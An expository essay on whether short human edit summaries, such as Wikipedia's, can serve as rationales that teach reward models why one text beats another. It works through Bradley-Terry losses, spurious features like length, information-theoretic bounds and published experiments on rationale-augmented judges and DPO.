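# Can short human edit summaries teach reward models why one output is better?

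## What a preference label leaves out and what an edit summary could add

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares pieces of text in place of a human reader, and developers build one to train another model. In the usual setting, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from a language model, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions then guide the language model's further training, which produces more drafts than people could read. This training moves the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including text no reader wanted, so the reward model's mistakes carry over.

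A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each consists of two outputs for the same prompt or purpose, plus a label that marks one of them as better. The person who chose usually had a reason, but the label doesn't record it. *GRAM-R²* (2025) observes that labelled preference data often lack these written reasons, called rationales, and trains a model to generate them afterwards. Edit histories seem to be a cheaper source of rationales, and one written by people. Wikipedia stores the text before and after every change, often with a short note from the person who made it, and software projects do much the same. The question is whether such notes are good enough to teach a reward model why the later version is better.

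### From a pair to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in detail. Every text y gets a score r(y), and the probability that a judge picks one text over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

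The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives something close to 1. Training looks for scores that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimizing this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Take two invented sentences about an invented museum.

- Version A: "The Tarnbeck Museum is a world-renowned destination whose stunning galleries delight crowds of visitors every year."
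- Version B: "The Tarnbeck Museum had 41,200 visitors in 2023." A footnote cites the museum's annual report.

Suppose a person marks B as better, and a half-trained reward model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, that probability would be only 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17. In both cases the next training step raises B's score relative to A's, but the push is stronger in the second, because its strength is one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, because the loss depends only on the difference between them.

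A model of this kind, called a scalar reward model, outputs one number per response and no text. In practice it is a language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into the number. A generative reward model, also called a judge, is a language model that writes an assessment of the two responses and then names the better one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes both kinds. The textbook also reprints a well-known set of instructions for a judge to give a short explanation before its verdict and not to let the length of the responses influence that verdict.

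A judge that gives reasons has not necessarily been taught which reasons are right. *R-Align* (2026) points out that developers still mostly train judges on the final verdict alone. In this outcome-only training, the judge earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it does not, regardless of its reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain that this is riskier for comparisons than for mathematics, where a wrong argument rarely produces the right number because so many wrong numbers are possible. A comparison has only two possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time. A judge can therefore be rewarded for spurious correctness, meaning a correct verdict supported by a reason that does not match the reference reason.

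### One label, several explanations

Version B of the museum sentence has no promotional words. It is also half as long as A (eight words against sixteen), contains a figure, and has a source. The label "B is better" fits each of these differences equally well.

The loss cannot separate them either. A crude scalar reward model could subtract 0.8 points for each promotional word (the tone model) or 0.3 points for every word (the length model). If "world-renowned", "stunning" and "delight" count as promotional, the tone model gives A −2.4 and B 0, while the length model gives A −4.8 and B −2.4. The gap is 2.4 in both cases, so on this pair both models give B a probability of 0.92 and have a loss of 0.087.

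Both models are then applied to a new pair: "A stunning museum" and "The museum opened in 1974 in a former grain warehouse beside the canal". The tone model favours the second, with a probability of 0.69. The length model favours the first, with a probability of 0.95, which is a confident error by the standards of an encyclopedia.

More data will help if the extra pairs include some in which the more neutral sentence is not the shorter one. If neutral sentences are nearly always shorter in the training set, a million pairs are about as ambiguous as one pair about whether tone or length made the output better. A spurious feature is a property that goes with the preferred output in the training data without making it better. Length is not always spurious, because an editor may have cut a sentence for being too long, but the label doesn't distinguish the two cases.

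Wang, Wang and colleagues call this problem causal ambiguity. In their description, a text has qualities z₁, z₂ and so on (accuracy, politeness, length), and each quality has a weight w₁, w₂ and so on in a given comparison. Ideally, the score would approximate the weighted sum of the qualities. But the weights change between comparisons, since accuracy matters far more than politeness in a factual question, and the label doesn't include them. A scalar model therefore relies on average weights from similar examples and from the dataset as a whole. If most of the preferred responses are detailed or polite, the model rewards detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. *R-Align* lists length and formatting as typical examples of this problem. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had already hypothesized that training on comparisons alone tends to pick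 up "trivial" features such as text length and the frequency of particular tokens.

### Edits as preference pairs

An edit pair is the text before and after a human edit, treated as a preference pair in which the later version is presumed better. *WikiPrefs* (2024) is a dataset of such pairs drawn from the histories of Wikipedia's featured articles. The edited revision becomes the chosen response, the original becomes the rejected one, and a language model supplies an instruction that both could plausibly answer. The training set has 63,345 pairs, each with the editor's comment in a separate field. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) treats edits the same way in a smaller and more careful collection of 1,282 pairs, in which expert writers revised paragraphs written by a language model.

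An edit leaves most of the text unchanged, so an edit pair has fewer differences to explain than two separately written answers, which can differ in dozens of ways. There can still be more than one difference, as the museum sentence shows. Edit pairs also have a drawback. Annotators who label a preference pair compare both texts and choose one, but with an edit pair we only infer that the later version is better because an editor made the change. That inference is wrong for vandalism, and it may be wrong for a well-meant edit that the next editor undoes.

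An edit summary is a short note in which an editor explains the content of a change and sometimes the reason for it (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, *Edisum*, 2024). *Learning to Model Editing Processes* (2022) compares it to a commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a code change. Wikipedia allows about 500 characters, and its page on edit summaries advises editors to summarize the change and give reasons that may not be clear to others. Editors write these notes for other editors, not to instruct a machine. Those readers want to know whether an edit needs checking, and they can open the before-and-after comparison with one click.

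The museum edit could carry any of three summaries, all invented here but all in the style of real ones.

By writing "ce", the editor claims to have copy-edited the text, improving the language without changing the substance. Wikipedia's guidance accepts the abbreviation where a brief note is enough. A reward model that interpreted "ce" correctly would attribute B's advantage to grammar and style, which is wrong for this edit because it replaced a claim about fame with a sourced number.

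A learner gets nothing from an edit summary like "tweaks", because the two versions already show that something changed. Wikipedia's page on edit summaries treats a summary like "I made some changes" as no better than a blank one.

The summary "rm promo wording" (rm is short for "remove") is much more useful. It gives a learner a reason to favour the tone model over the length model, which the label could not do. But it doesn't mention the new figure or its source, so a learner that relied on the summary might treat them as incidental. It also describes what the editor did but not why, so the reader must already know that promotional language breaks Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Šakota and colleagues distinguish the "what" of an edit from the "why", and counting would show how often real summaries include the "why".

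All three notes could accompany the same change. The note a learner receives depends on the editor's habits and how rushed the editor is. The learner already has both texts, so a summary is useful only if it makes one explanation of the change more likely than another.

### Ways to use a rationale

The most direct way to use an edit summary is to train the reward model to write it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators choose the better of two responses, state how much better it is, and write a justification. The researchers then train a model called a Pairwise Justifier. It receives the prompt, both responses and the question of which is better, and it learns by next-word prediction to produce the human's justification, followed by a fixed sentence that names the winner. Chakrabarty and colleagues also train models to write a rationale along with the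 verdict, and they try a variant that puts the rationale into the model's input. A language model that had seen a few examples by professional writers generates their rationales, which are available only during training. Applied to the museum edit, this method would teach a model to write "rm promo wording, B is better", but it would just as readily teach it to write "tweaks, B is better" if the editor's summary were only "tweaks".

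A scalar reward model can predict categories of reasons, even though it cannot generate text. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips of behaviour and record their preference along with labels for the reasons behind it. The reward model learns to predict both the reward and those labels.

A rationale can also serve as a reference for grading a judge's reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues let the judge write a free-form assessment and have a second language model compare its main points with those in a human critique. A correct verdict earns a reward, which is larger if the reasons match. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) breaks the judge's assessment into a list of reasons and gives a larger reward when the reasons that match the human's come near the top. A judge's rationale consistency is the share of the human's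 reasons that it also gives. This use of rationales depends heavily on how complete the reference is. If the reference were the edit summary "rm promo wording", a judge that favoured version B for its neutral tone would score well, but one that favoured it for citing a source would get no credit for its reason, even though the reason is a good one.

A rationale could also supply criteria. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model that takes a list of weighted criteria as part of its input. It gives each response one score per criterion, and the weighted sum of those scores replaces the single score in the formula above. If "rm promo wording" became the criterion "free of promotional language", with all the weight on it, length would have no formal role in the comparison. But somebody has to fix the criteria in advance, which is feasible for checking citations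 or database queries and much less so for open conversation, where the qualities that count keep changing.

The oldest and simplest use of edit summaries is to filter data. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes searching Wikipedia's history for edits whose summaries mention reverting suspected vandalism, then making 1.4 million training pairs with the restored text as the better one. In *It's All Relative*, Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser (2023) searched summaries for terms connected with neutrality and used the resulting pairs to train a model that scores bias. The model still sees only two texts and a label, but the label has a narrower meaning because the pairs now mostly share one reason. This works only if the summary contains a term the search can find. A search for neutrality terms would miss the museum edit if its summary were "ce".

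### What would count as an improvement

People add rationales to preference data hoping that the reward model will generalize better, be better calibrated and rely less on spurious features. A fair test of each benefit compares two reward models trained from the same base model on the same pairs, one with the rationales and one without.

Generalization means accuracy on comparisons unlike those in training. It is usually measured as the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the human-preferred output the higher score. RewardBench, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues use, has 2,985 such tasks in conversation, safety and reasoning. Test pairs from outside Wikipedia would best show whether a model trained on Wikipedia edits generalizes.

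Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often people have the predicted preferences. To measure it, researchers take all the comparisons in which the model gave one side a probability of, for example, about 70%, and check whether people preferred that side about 70% of the time. Repeating this at every level of confidence gives a calibration curve, and calibration error is a single number that summarizes how far the curve is from the ideal. A scalar model produces the probability through σ. A judge that only names a winner gives no probability, so researchers have to get one another way, for instance by running the judge many times and counting its verdicts.

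Testing whether a reward model resists a spurious feature requires pairs in which the feature favors one output and quality favors the other, as with the stunning museum and the grain warehouse. Another method is to change only the feature, for example by padding a response with empty sentences, and see whether the score changes. Ordinary test pairs from the same source as the training pairs are not enough, because the shorter output is usually better in those too, so the length model passes.

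Edit summaries can bring any of these gains only if rationales help at all, even careful ones that annotators wrote for the purpose. The summaries must also be good rationales, which means they are informative about the change, honest about the motive, and consistent across editors. Whether these conditions hold could well differ depending on how the rationale is used. A model trained to write out its reasons will learn from the bad summaries as well as the good ones, whereas a filter can skip every Wikipedia edit summarized as "tweaks" and still find a million pairs.

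## Theory: when a stated reason carries information the label lacks

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a rationale adds to the texts it accompanies. Its basic quantity is entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 0.7 has 0.88 bits. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, apply the idea to preference pairs. They write Z for the preference, S for the prompt and the two responses, and R for the rationale, and they study the conditional mutual information:

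I(Z;R|S) = H(Z|S) − H(Z|S,R)

H(Z|S) is a reader's uncertainty about which response a person prefers, given the prompt and both responses. H(Z|S,R) is the uncertainty left after the reader also sees the rationale. The difference is how much the rationale adds to what the prompt and responses already reveal about the preference.

### Three regimes

To calculate this quantity, Just and colleagues reduce the rationale to one bit, which records the response it favours. A remark that the first response is more concise counts as a vote for that response. The vote matches the person's actual preference with probability β. Suppose the texts alone make it 70% likely that the person prefers the first response.

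- Uninformative (β = 0.5): the vote is no better than a coin toss, and I(Z;R|S) is 0.
- Moderately informative (β between 0.5 and 1): the information rises with β. At β = 0.8 it is 0.24 bits.
- Maximally informative (β = 1): the vote always matches the preference and removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty.

If the texts already made the preference 99% certain, even a perfect rationale could add only 0.08 bits. In the formula, the model's prediction and its error appear only as a sum, which is the true probability of the preference. The information therefore depends on how uncertain the preference really is, not on how badly a model has misjudged it. This doesn't quite support the conclusion of Just and colleagues that rationales are most useful where a model that reads only the texts is overconfident.

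A bigger problem with the maximally informative regime is that it includes the rationale "B is better", which gives no reason. In training data the label already records that B won, and in an edit pair we know which version came later without a summary.

### What the generalization bound compares

Just and colleagues also derive a bound on the generalization error, which here means the gap between a model's average loss on its training pairs and its expected loss on new pairs from the same source. With n training pairs, θ for the trained model's parameters and σ for a limit on how widely the loss varies, the bounds are:

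with rationales: gap ≤ √( (2σ²/n) · [I(θ;Z) + η₁ + δ] )

without rationales: gap ≤ √( (2σ²/n) · [I(θ;Z) + I(θ;S|Z)] )

I(θ;Z) is the information the parameters retain about the labels, and it should be similar in both cases. I(θ;S|Z) is the information they retain about the particular texts in the training set. Rationales therefore lower the bound if η₁ + δ is smaller than I(θ;S|Z).

The result requires that the loss not take extreme values too often. The rationale must also nearly determine which response won, and the label must nearly determine the rationale, leaving at most η₁ of uncertainty. Finally, a model trained with rationales must retain almost no information (at most δ) from the texts beyond what the label and rationale contain.

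Both results are upper bounds, so the case with the smaller bound can still have the larger gap. For example, bounds of 0.1 and 0.3 are compatible with true gaps of 0.09 and 0.02. The bounds can also be very loose. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) points out that mutual information can be infinite even where good generalization is easy to prove.

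The bound also assumes a model that reads the rationale when it makes its prediction. Such a model can take the verdict from the rationale and largely ignore the texts, which is why the condition on δ is plausible. A deployed reward model scores new drafts that come with no human note, so it has to have learned something from the texts. (In their experiments, Just and colleagues instead train models to write the rationales, which the theorem doesn't describe.)

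The condition on η₁ is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn from edit summaries. Suppose the later version won and the summary is equally likely to mention promotion, sourcing, grammar or length. The choice among these four adds 2 bits to η₁ and loosens the bound, whereas "B is better" adds nothing. The name of the deciding feature therefore counts as irrelevant detail under the bound. The bound also covers only new pairs from the same source, so it does not protect against the length model in the museum example.

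### Which text won and which feature decided it

Unless the label itself is in doubt, a rationale can help with later comparisons only by revealing something about the deciding feature. A more suitable measure can be adapted from work on choosing which pairs to show annotators. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that picks the pair with the highest mutual information between the annotator's answer and the reward model's parameters. The equivalent for a rationale would be I(θ;R|S,Z), the information that the rationale R adds about the right parameters θ when the texts S and the label Z are already known. This is zero for a rationale that only repeats the label, such as "B is better."

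Suppose two explanations, "shorter is better" and "less promotional is better", fit every label in a training set equally well, and the odds between them are 1:1. Suppose also that an editor's summary mentions promotion with probability 0.4 if promotion is what matters, and with probability 0.05 if length is what matters, because a few editors will mention promotion anyway. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.4 / 0.05 = 8. One summary like "rm promo wording" moves the odds to 8:1 in favour of the promotion explanation.

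Real summaries are less reliable. Suppose that 35% of them have nothing to do with the true reason, and that these mention promotion 20% of the time:

if promotion matters: 0.65 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.33

if length matters: 0.65 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.1025

The ratio falls to about 3.2. Three independent summaries that all mention promotion still give odds of 3.2³, or about 33:1. The summary "Tweaks" is equally likely under both explanations, so any number of summaries like it would leave the odds at 1:1.

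Three mentions in a row would be unlikely, though, because even if promotion is what matters, only a third of the summaries mention it. Each summary that doesn't mention it shifts the odds slightly towards length (by a factor of 0.67 / 0.8975, or 0.75). On average, it takes about 18 summaries to reach 33:1. That is still very few for Wikipedia, and random noise in the summaries only raises the number required.

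Agreement among summaries is weaker evidence if editors may share a habit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that editors as a group like to justify cuts by complaining about promotion, so that 33% of summaries mention it even when length is the real reason. The probability that three summaries all mention promotion is then 0.8 × 0.1025³ + 0.2 × 0.33³, or about 0.008, under the length explanation, and 0.33³, or about 0.036, under the promotion explanation. The odds in favor of promotion are 4.5:1 instead of 33:1. More summaries cannot raise them above 5:1, because the habit produces the same summaries as a real concern about promotion.

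A learner that ignored this possibility would do worse. If the habit existed and length were the true reason, each summary would on average multiply the learner's odds in favour of promotion by about 1.2. After a hundred summaries, the odds would typically exceed a hundred million to one in favour of the wrong explanation. A learner would make the same mistake on a smaller scale if one editor pasted the same summary into a hundred edits and it counted them as independent opinions.

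### How many explained examples a learner needs

In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) give a more general account of the value of reasons. They study learners that see worked reasoning during training but are tested only on the final answer, which is closer to the position of a deployed reward model. Their measure for comparing two hypotheses is the negative logarithm of the probability that both would produce the same answer and the same reasoning on a random training example.

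In the museum case, the tone and length hypotheses always give the same label in training. With labels alone they agree with probability 1, so the measure is −log 1 = 0 and no amount of data can separate them. If they would give the same reason for only half the pairs, the measure is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Altabaa and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed is at most the logarithm of the number of hypotheses plus log(1/error probability), all divided by this measure. For two hypotheses and a 5% risk of error, the bound is six pairs. They also prove a version for data in which only some examples are explained. Each unexplained example contributes less information, but doesn't reduce what the explained ones contribute.

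These results assume that the correct hypothesis reproduces every reason exactly. If it doesn't, reasons can do harm. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case where some hypothesis gets every answer right but none gets any reasoning right. If the learner counts an example as wrong unless both parts match, every hypothesis fails on every example, and the learner can no longer use the answers to choose between them. A reward model that had to reproduce editors' exact summaries could have a milder version of this problem. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) reaches a compatible result, that learning from verbal feedback is more efficient than learning from rewards when one piece of feedback removes a lot of uncertainty about the reward.

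### Whether the learner understands the explanation

In the odds example, the learner knows what "promo" means. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, examined learners that have to work out such meanings. They distinguish explanations used as targets that a model learns to write, as inputs that it reads, and as priors that constrain what it can learn. They favour inputs, but warn that human explanations often reveal the label, so a model that reads an example's own explanation at test time is partly given the answer. Their own model therefore retrieves explanations written for other examples.

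In the artificial task used to test this, each example is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one integer appears more often than another. A code at the start of the sequence determines which two integers to count, and the explanation names them. With 5,000 training examples and 500 codes, a language model without explanations reached about 62% accuracy. Retrieving explanations raised accuracy to more than 98%, while training on ten times as many examples without explanations raised it only to 87%.

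The same setup failed at the task that matters most here, teaching the model which of two correlated features to use. Hase and Bansal gave each sequence a second pair of integers whose counts always pointed to the same label as the first pair's in training, but not in the test. The explanations did not lead the model to the right pair, even when retrieval was perfect and the explanation contained only the two integers to count. Accuracy stayed near 75%, which a model gets by answering "yes" whenever either pair suggests it. Two extra integers at the end of a sequence of integers don't look like an instruction, and training data in which both pairs always agreed gave the model no evidence that they were one.

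Hase and Bansal also found no significant gain on three real datasets with human explanations. They suggest that at least one of six preconditions was missing. The explanation must help the model infer something it could not easily infer from the input, be relevant to other examples, be easy to match to them, and be in a form the model can interpret. The classifier and the retrieval system must also each be reasonably good before the other starts to learn.

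Explanations can sometimes help a model separate correlated features. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) trained agents on tasks where several features each predicted the reward perfectly during training but were no longer correlated in the test. Agents that also learned to predict verbal explanations separated the features. Hase and Bansal expected language models to learn to interpret explanations from their general training, and with "rm promo wording" a current model has a great advantage over one that must learn what bare integers mean. Understanding "ce" helps less, because it doesn't show which change the editor cared about.

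### Asking people which features mattered

Researchers can ask people directly for the information a label lacks instead of interpreting whatever note they left. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which of two examples they prefer, both overall and on each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. The reward is a weighted sum of feature scores, and training combines the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a similar loss for each feature.

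They also infer that any feature a person doesn't mention didn't matter to this choice. The method then swaps that feature between the two examples and keeps the label. Suppose someone prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature. The method adds a new pair in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). If length were the unmentioned feature in the museum example, the swap would create the kind of pair the training set lacked, in which a long neutral sentence beats a short promotional one.

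In simulations with six mushroom features, this approach needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference labels to learn accurate rewards, especially when only one feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task with real written descriptions, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. In a study with 36 participants, those who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only made comparisons, although 12 people per group is too few to rule out a moderate difference. The researchers gave participants the scoring rules for the mushrooms, so the study shows that people can report a reason they were given, but it does not show that they know their own reasons.

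Treating whatever an edit summary leaves out as irrelevant is risky. The summary "rm promo wording" doesn't mention the museum's citation, so a program could move the citation to the promotional version and keep the label, which would teach the reward model that sources don't matter. Peng and colleagues assume irrelevance only within the particular comparison, and acknowledge that swapping features may be difficult in text. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) avoids swaps by collecting judgments of which of two responses is better on a named concept, such as helpfulness or coherence. It chooses the questions with the highest expected information gain.

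*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of features with free-form reasons. A language model turns a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space where the reward model represents a robot's behaviour. The reward model is then trained so that the part of the representation along that direction accounts for the preference, and the rest gives the two clips being compared about the same score.

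In the simulated training data, colour always identified the larger cube within a task, but the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other. After the colours were swapped, a model trained without reasons chose correctly in 60% of pairs on the picking task. A method adapted from Peng and colleagues, which only added a loss for the stated reason, reached 62%, and the new method reached 82%. Without the constraint on the remainder, the new method's average accuracy across tasks fell from 87% to 73%. A model can apparently learn to recognize the stated reason and still base its preference on colour, unless training discourages it from using colour.

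The method reached 78% on the picking task even with reasons on only a quarter of the pairs. But the contrast between the two tasks probably helped, since a direction that meant "red" in one would have failed in the other. The reasons were also synthetic and always true, and Hwang and colleagues list the assumption that reasons are reliable as a limitation.

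## Experiments that train models to write out the reasons

Developers of language models usually use a simpler method than Hwang and colleagues did, adding the reason to the training text so that the model learns to write it. Two experiments with this method seem to contradict each other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a judge that learned to write human justifications picked the better response less often than one that learned only the label. Just and colleagues found that models that learned to write machine-made rationales gave better answers than models trained on labels alone, and needed about a third as many preference pairs.

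### A judge that imitates human justifications

For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators compared each pair of responses. They could not declare a tie, and they had little guidance on what to write in their justifications. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues dropped the pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, which left 6,766 pairs for training. They also split each justification into an elaboration and a statement that names the preferred response. The statement averages about 130 characters, and the two parts together average about 500. Roughly half of the statements contain the word "because", and the rest name the preferred response without explaining the choice.

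Every model in the table below started from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The numbers are accuracies on RewardBench, and the overall score is the mean of its four categories. Chat contrasts good replies with bad ones, and Chat-Hard contrasts great replies with merely good ones. Safety covers when to refuse a request. Reasoning contrasts correct and incorrect answers in mathematics and programming.

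| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge, no further training | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Judge trained on the bare label | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Judge trained on the statement only | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Judge trained on full justifications, up to three per task | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
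| Judge trained on full justifications, one per task | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| Scalar model, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Scalar model, loss weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The judge trained with full justifications scored 1.9 points lower on average than the one trained on bare labels. Most of the gap comes from Reasoning, where a 6-point drop lowered the average by 1.5 points. Drops in Safety and Chat together lowered it by about one more point, while a gain in Chat-Hard raised it by half a point.

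These justifications should help most on Chat-Hard, because the annotators did much the same job of separating great general answers from good ones. The gain there was 2.2 points, or about 10 of the category's 456 tasks. The official answer for some of the category's tasks is GPT-4's judgment rather than a person's. The result is therefore only weak evidence that human reasons help on tasks close to the data they came from.

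The loss on Reasoning is harder to dismiss. The judge trained on full justifications scored slightly below the untrained model, while the judge trained on bare labels gained almost five points. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that reasons from general conversation are hard to extend to specialized fields like mathematics and code. The judge trained on justifications had also learned to write roughly four sentences in an annotator's style before choosing. This may have contributed to the loss, because saying that one program is clearer and better explained does not identify a bug in it.

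They explain the overall result by saying that a model can work out why one response is better more effectively on its own than when it has to ground its choice in a human explanation. Another possible explanation is the training loss, because next-word prediction counts every word of the target. In a 100-word justification, only one or two words determine which response wins, and the rest are the annotator's prose. The bare-label judge is trained only on the verdict. If this is the problem, the training method is more to blame than the reasons.

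*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) provides some evidence for that. It compares several ways of training on rationales in tasks where a model must understand a text and label it. Only one, called Align, consistently beat training on labels alone. Align balances learning the rationale against learning the label, and the experiments showed that preserving the label objective was critical. The judge in HelpSteer2-Preference had no separate label objective.

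The statement-only judge is the closest of these to a model trained on edit summaries, since its training targets are short and many of them contain no reason. Compared with training on the bare label, it gained 0.3 points each on Chat and Safety, but lost 1.3 on Chat-Hard and 5.6 on Reasoning. The long notes, by contrast, produced a small gain on Chat-Hard. This result applies to the mixture of notes people produce when nobody tells them what to write, and a judge might do differently if every short note contained a real reason.

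The number of justifications per task made a large difference. With one per task, Chat-Hard accuracy was 71.7, barely above the untrained model's 70.2. With up to three, it rose to 82.2, and the overall score rose from 86.1 to 88.1. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues attribute the gain to more diverse reasoning paths. But the larger set has almost four times as many training examples (23,487 against 6,287), so part of the gain could come from extra training. Repeating each single justification three times would have been a useful control. Either way, the result is discouraging for Wikipedia, where each edit has one summary by one editor.

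Both scalar models beat every judge. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues think the judge has the harder task because it must in effect score both responses and then compare them. The order of the responses can also affect a judge, but not a scalar model, which scores each response separately. In the data, Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, and showing each pair in both orders added 1.3 points to the judge's overall score.

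The better scalar model did use one extra piece of information from the annotators, the strength of their preference. Its loss is the usual one multiplied by a number m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If an annotator rated version B much better in the museum pair, the pair's loss would rise from 0.37 to 1.11, giving it three times as much influence on the model. Using this one-digit rating added 1.2 points to the score. Starting from a model already trained on separate helpfulness ratings, and then extrapolating the change in its weights, brought the score to 94.1. Edit pairs have no such rating, although a program could perhaps estimate one from how much of the text the editor changed.

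The researchers used the test benchmark, RewardBench, to choose which checkpoints to report, so all these scores call for some caution. They saved each model every 10 training steps and tested the three checkpoints with the lowest validation loss plus the last one. They did this for three learning rates per model and reported the highest score. If the scores of these 12 candidates varied randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would average about 0.8 points above their mean. Every model had this advantage, so it mostly cancels out in comparisons, but the gap of 0.3 points between the statement and the full justification is still too small to interpret. The six-point gap on Reasoning is too large for this selection to explain. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues warn that a larger dataset, another domain or more structured justifications could change the outcome.

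### Rationales as an extra term in the loss

Just and colleagues did not train a judge. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO defines a score by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself from before preference training:

r(y) = λ · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the text y after the prompt, π_ref(y) is the probability under the frozen copy, and λ is a constant. A text scores well if training has made it more likely. Rationale-DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss and adds a second term:

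loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) − γ · log π(rationale | prompt, chosen, rejected)

The second term is ordinary next-word prediction. The model takes the prompt, both responses and which one won as input, and learns to write the rationale. The constant γ sets the weight of this task and was 2 in the main experiments.

Suppose λ is 1 and training has made version B of the museum sentence 1.5 times as likely as before and version A 0.75 times as likely. The gap in scores is log(1.5/0.75), or 0.69, so the first term gives B a 0.67 probability of winning and adds 0.41 to the loss. If the model gives the rationale a probability of 1%, the second term adds 2 × 4.6, or 9.2. A 40-word sentence will usually have a far lower probability than that, so the explanation can make up most of the loss unless the training code averages over words.

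But unlike the judge in HelpSteer2-Preference, the model still has a loss term devoted entirely to the label, however much prose it learns to write. After training, it answers prompts without writing rationales, so learning to explain can improve its answers only through the parameters that the two tasks share.

Just and colleagues took 12,000 training pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback, and trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In most experiments, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and also used it to write the rationales. They then had the trained models answer 512 test prompts and asked GPT-4o to pick the better of two answers.

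On Orca, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to reach a win rate of around 60% against a model that had only learned to imitate the preferred responses. Rationale-DPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and later exceeded 66%. In direct comparisons, Rationale-DPO trained on only 1,000 pairs won more often than a DPO model trained on at least 11,000, and with more data it won over 60% of the time on both datasets. Rationales from two other small models worked about as well as Mistral's own.

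Answer length complicates this. On Orca, DPO answers averaged 2,021 characters (the unit appears to be characters) and rationale-DPO answers averaged 364. On UltraFeedback, the averages were 2,066 and 1,299. Just and colleagues mention DPO's known tendency to exploit length, and the preferred responses in UltraFeedback are indeed longer than the rejected ones, at 1,305 characters against 1,124. In Orca, the preferred responses are shorter, at 784 against 978, yet the DPO model trained on them wrote answers more than twice that long. That model seems to have drifted away from its training data rather than learned the wrong preference, which makes it a weak baseline.

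GPT-4o was also asked which response was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", so a model that had learned only to be brief would have had an advantage. Just and colleagues report two checks that don't depend on this wording. Adding rationales raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following, even after its correction for length. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, exact-match accuracy rose slightly, from 34.9% to 35.7% for the models trained on Orca and from 31.5% to 33.1% for those trained on UltraFeedback.

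### General and detailed reasons

For the Orca pairs, Just and colleagues generated general rationales, which explain the preference at a high level, and detailed ones, which refer to specific parts of the prompt and the responses. Models trained on the general rationales reached a high win rate sooner. Just and colleagues think this is because general rationales share features such as clarity, conciseness and directness across many pairs, so the model can apply what it learns from one pair to others.

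At first sight, this result favors edit summaries, because a summary like "Rm promo wording" is also general and names a fault that thousands of other sentences share. The result is also the opposite of what we would expect if a learner needed to know exactly what was wrong with each sentence.

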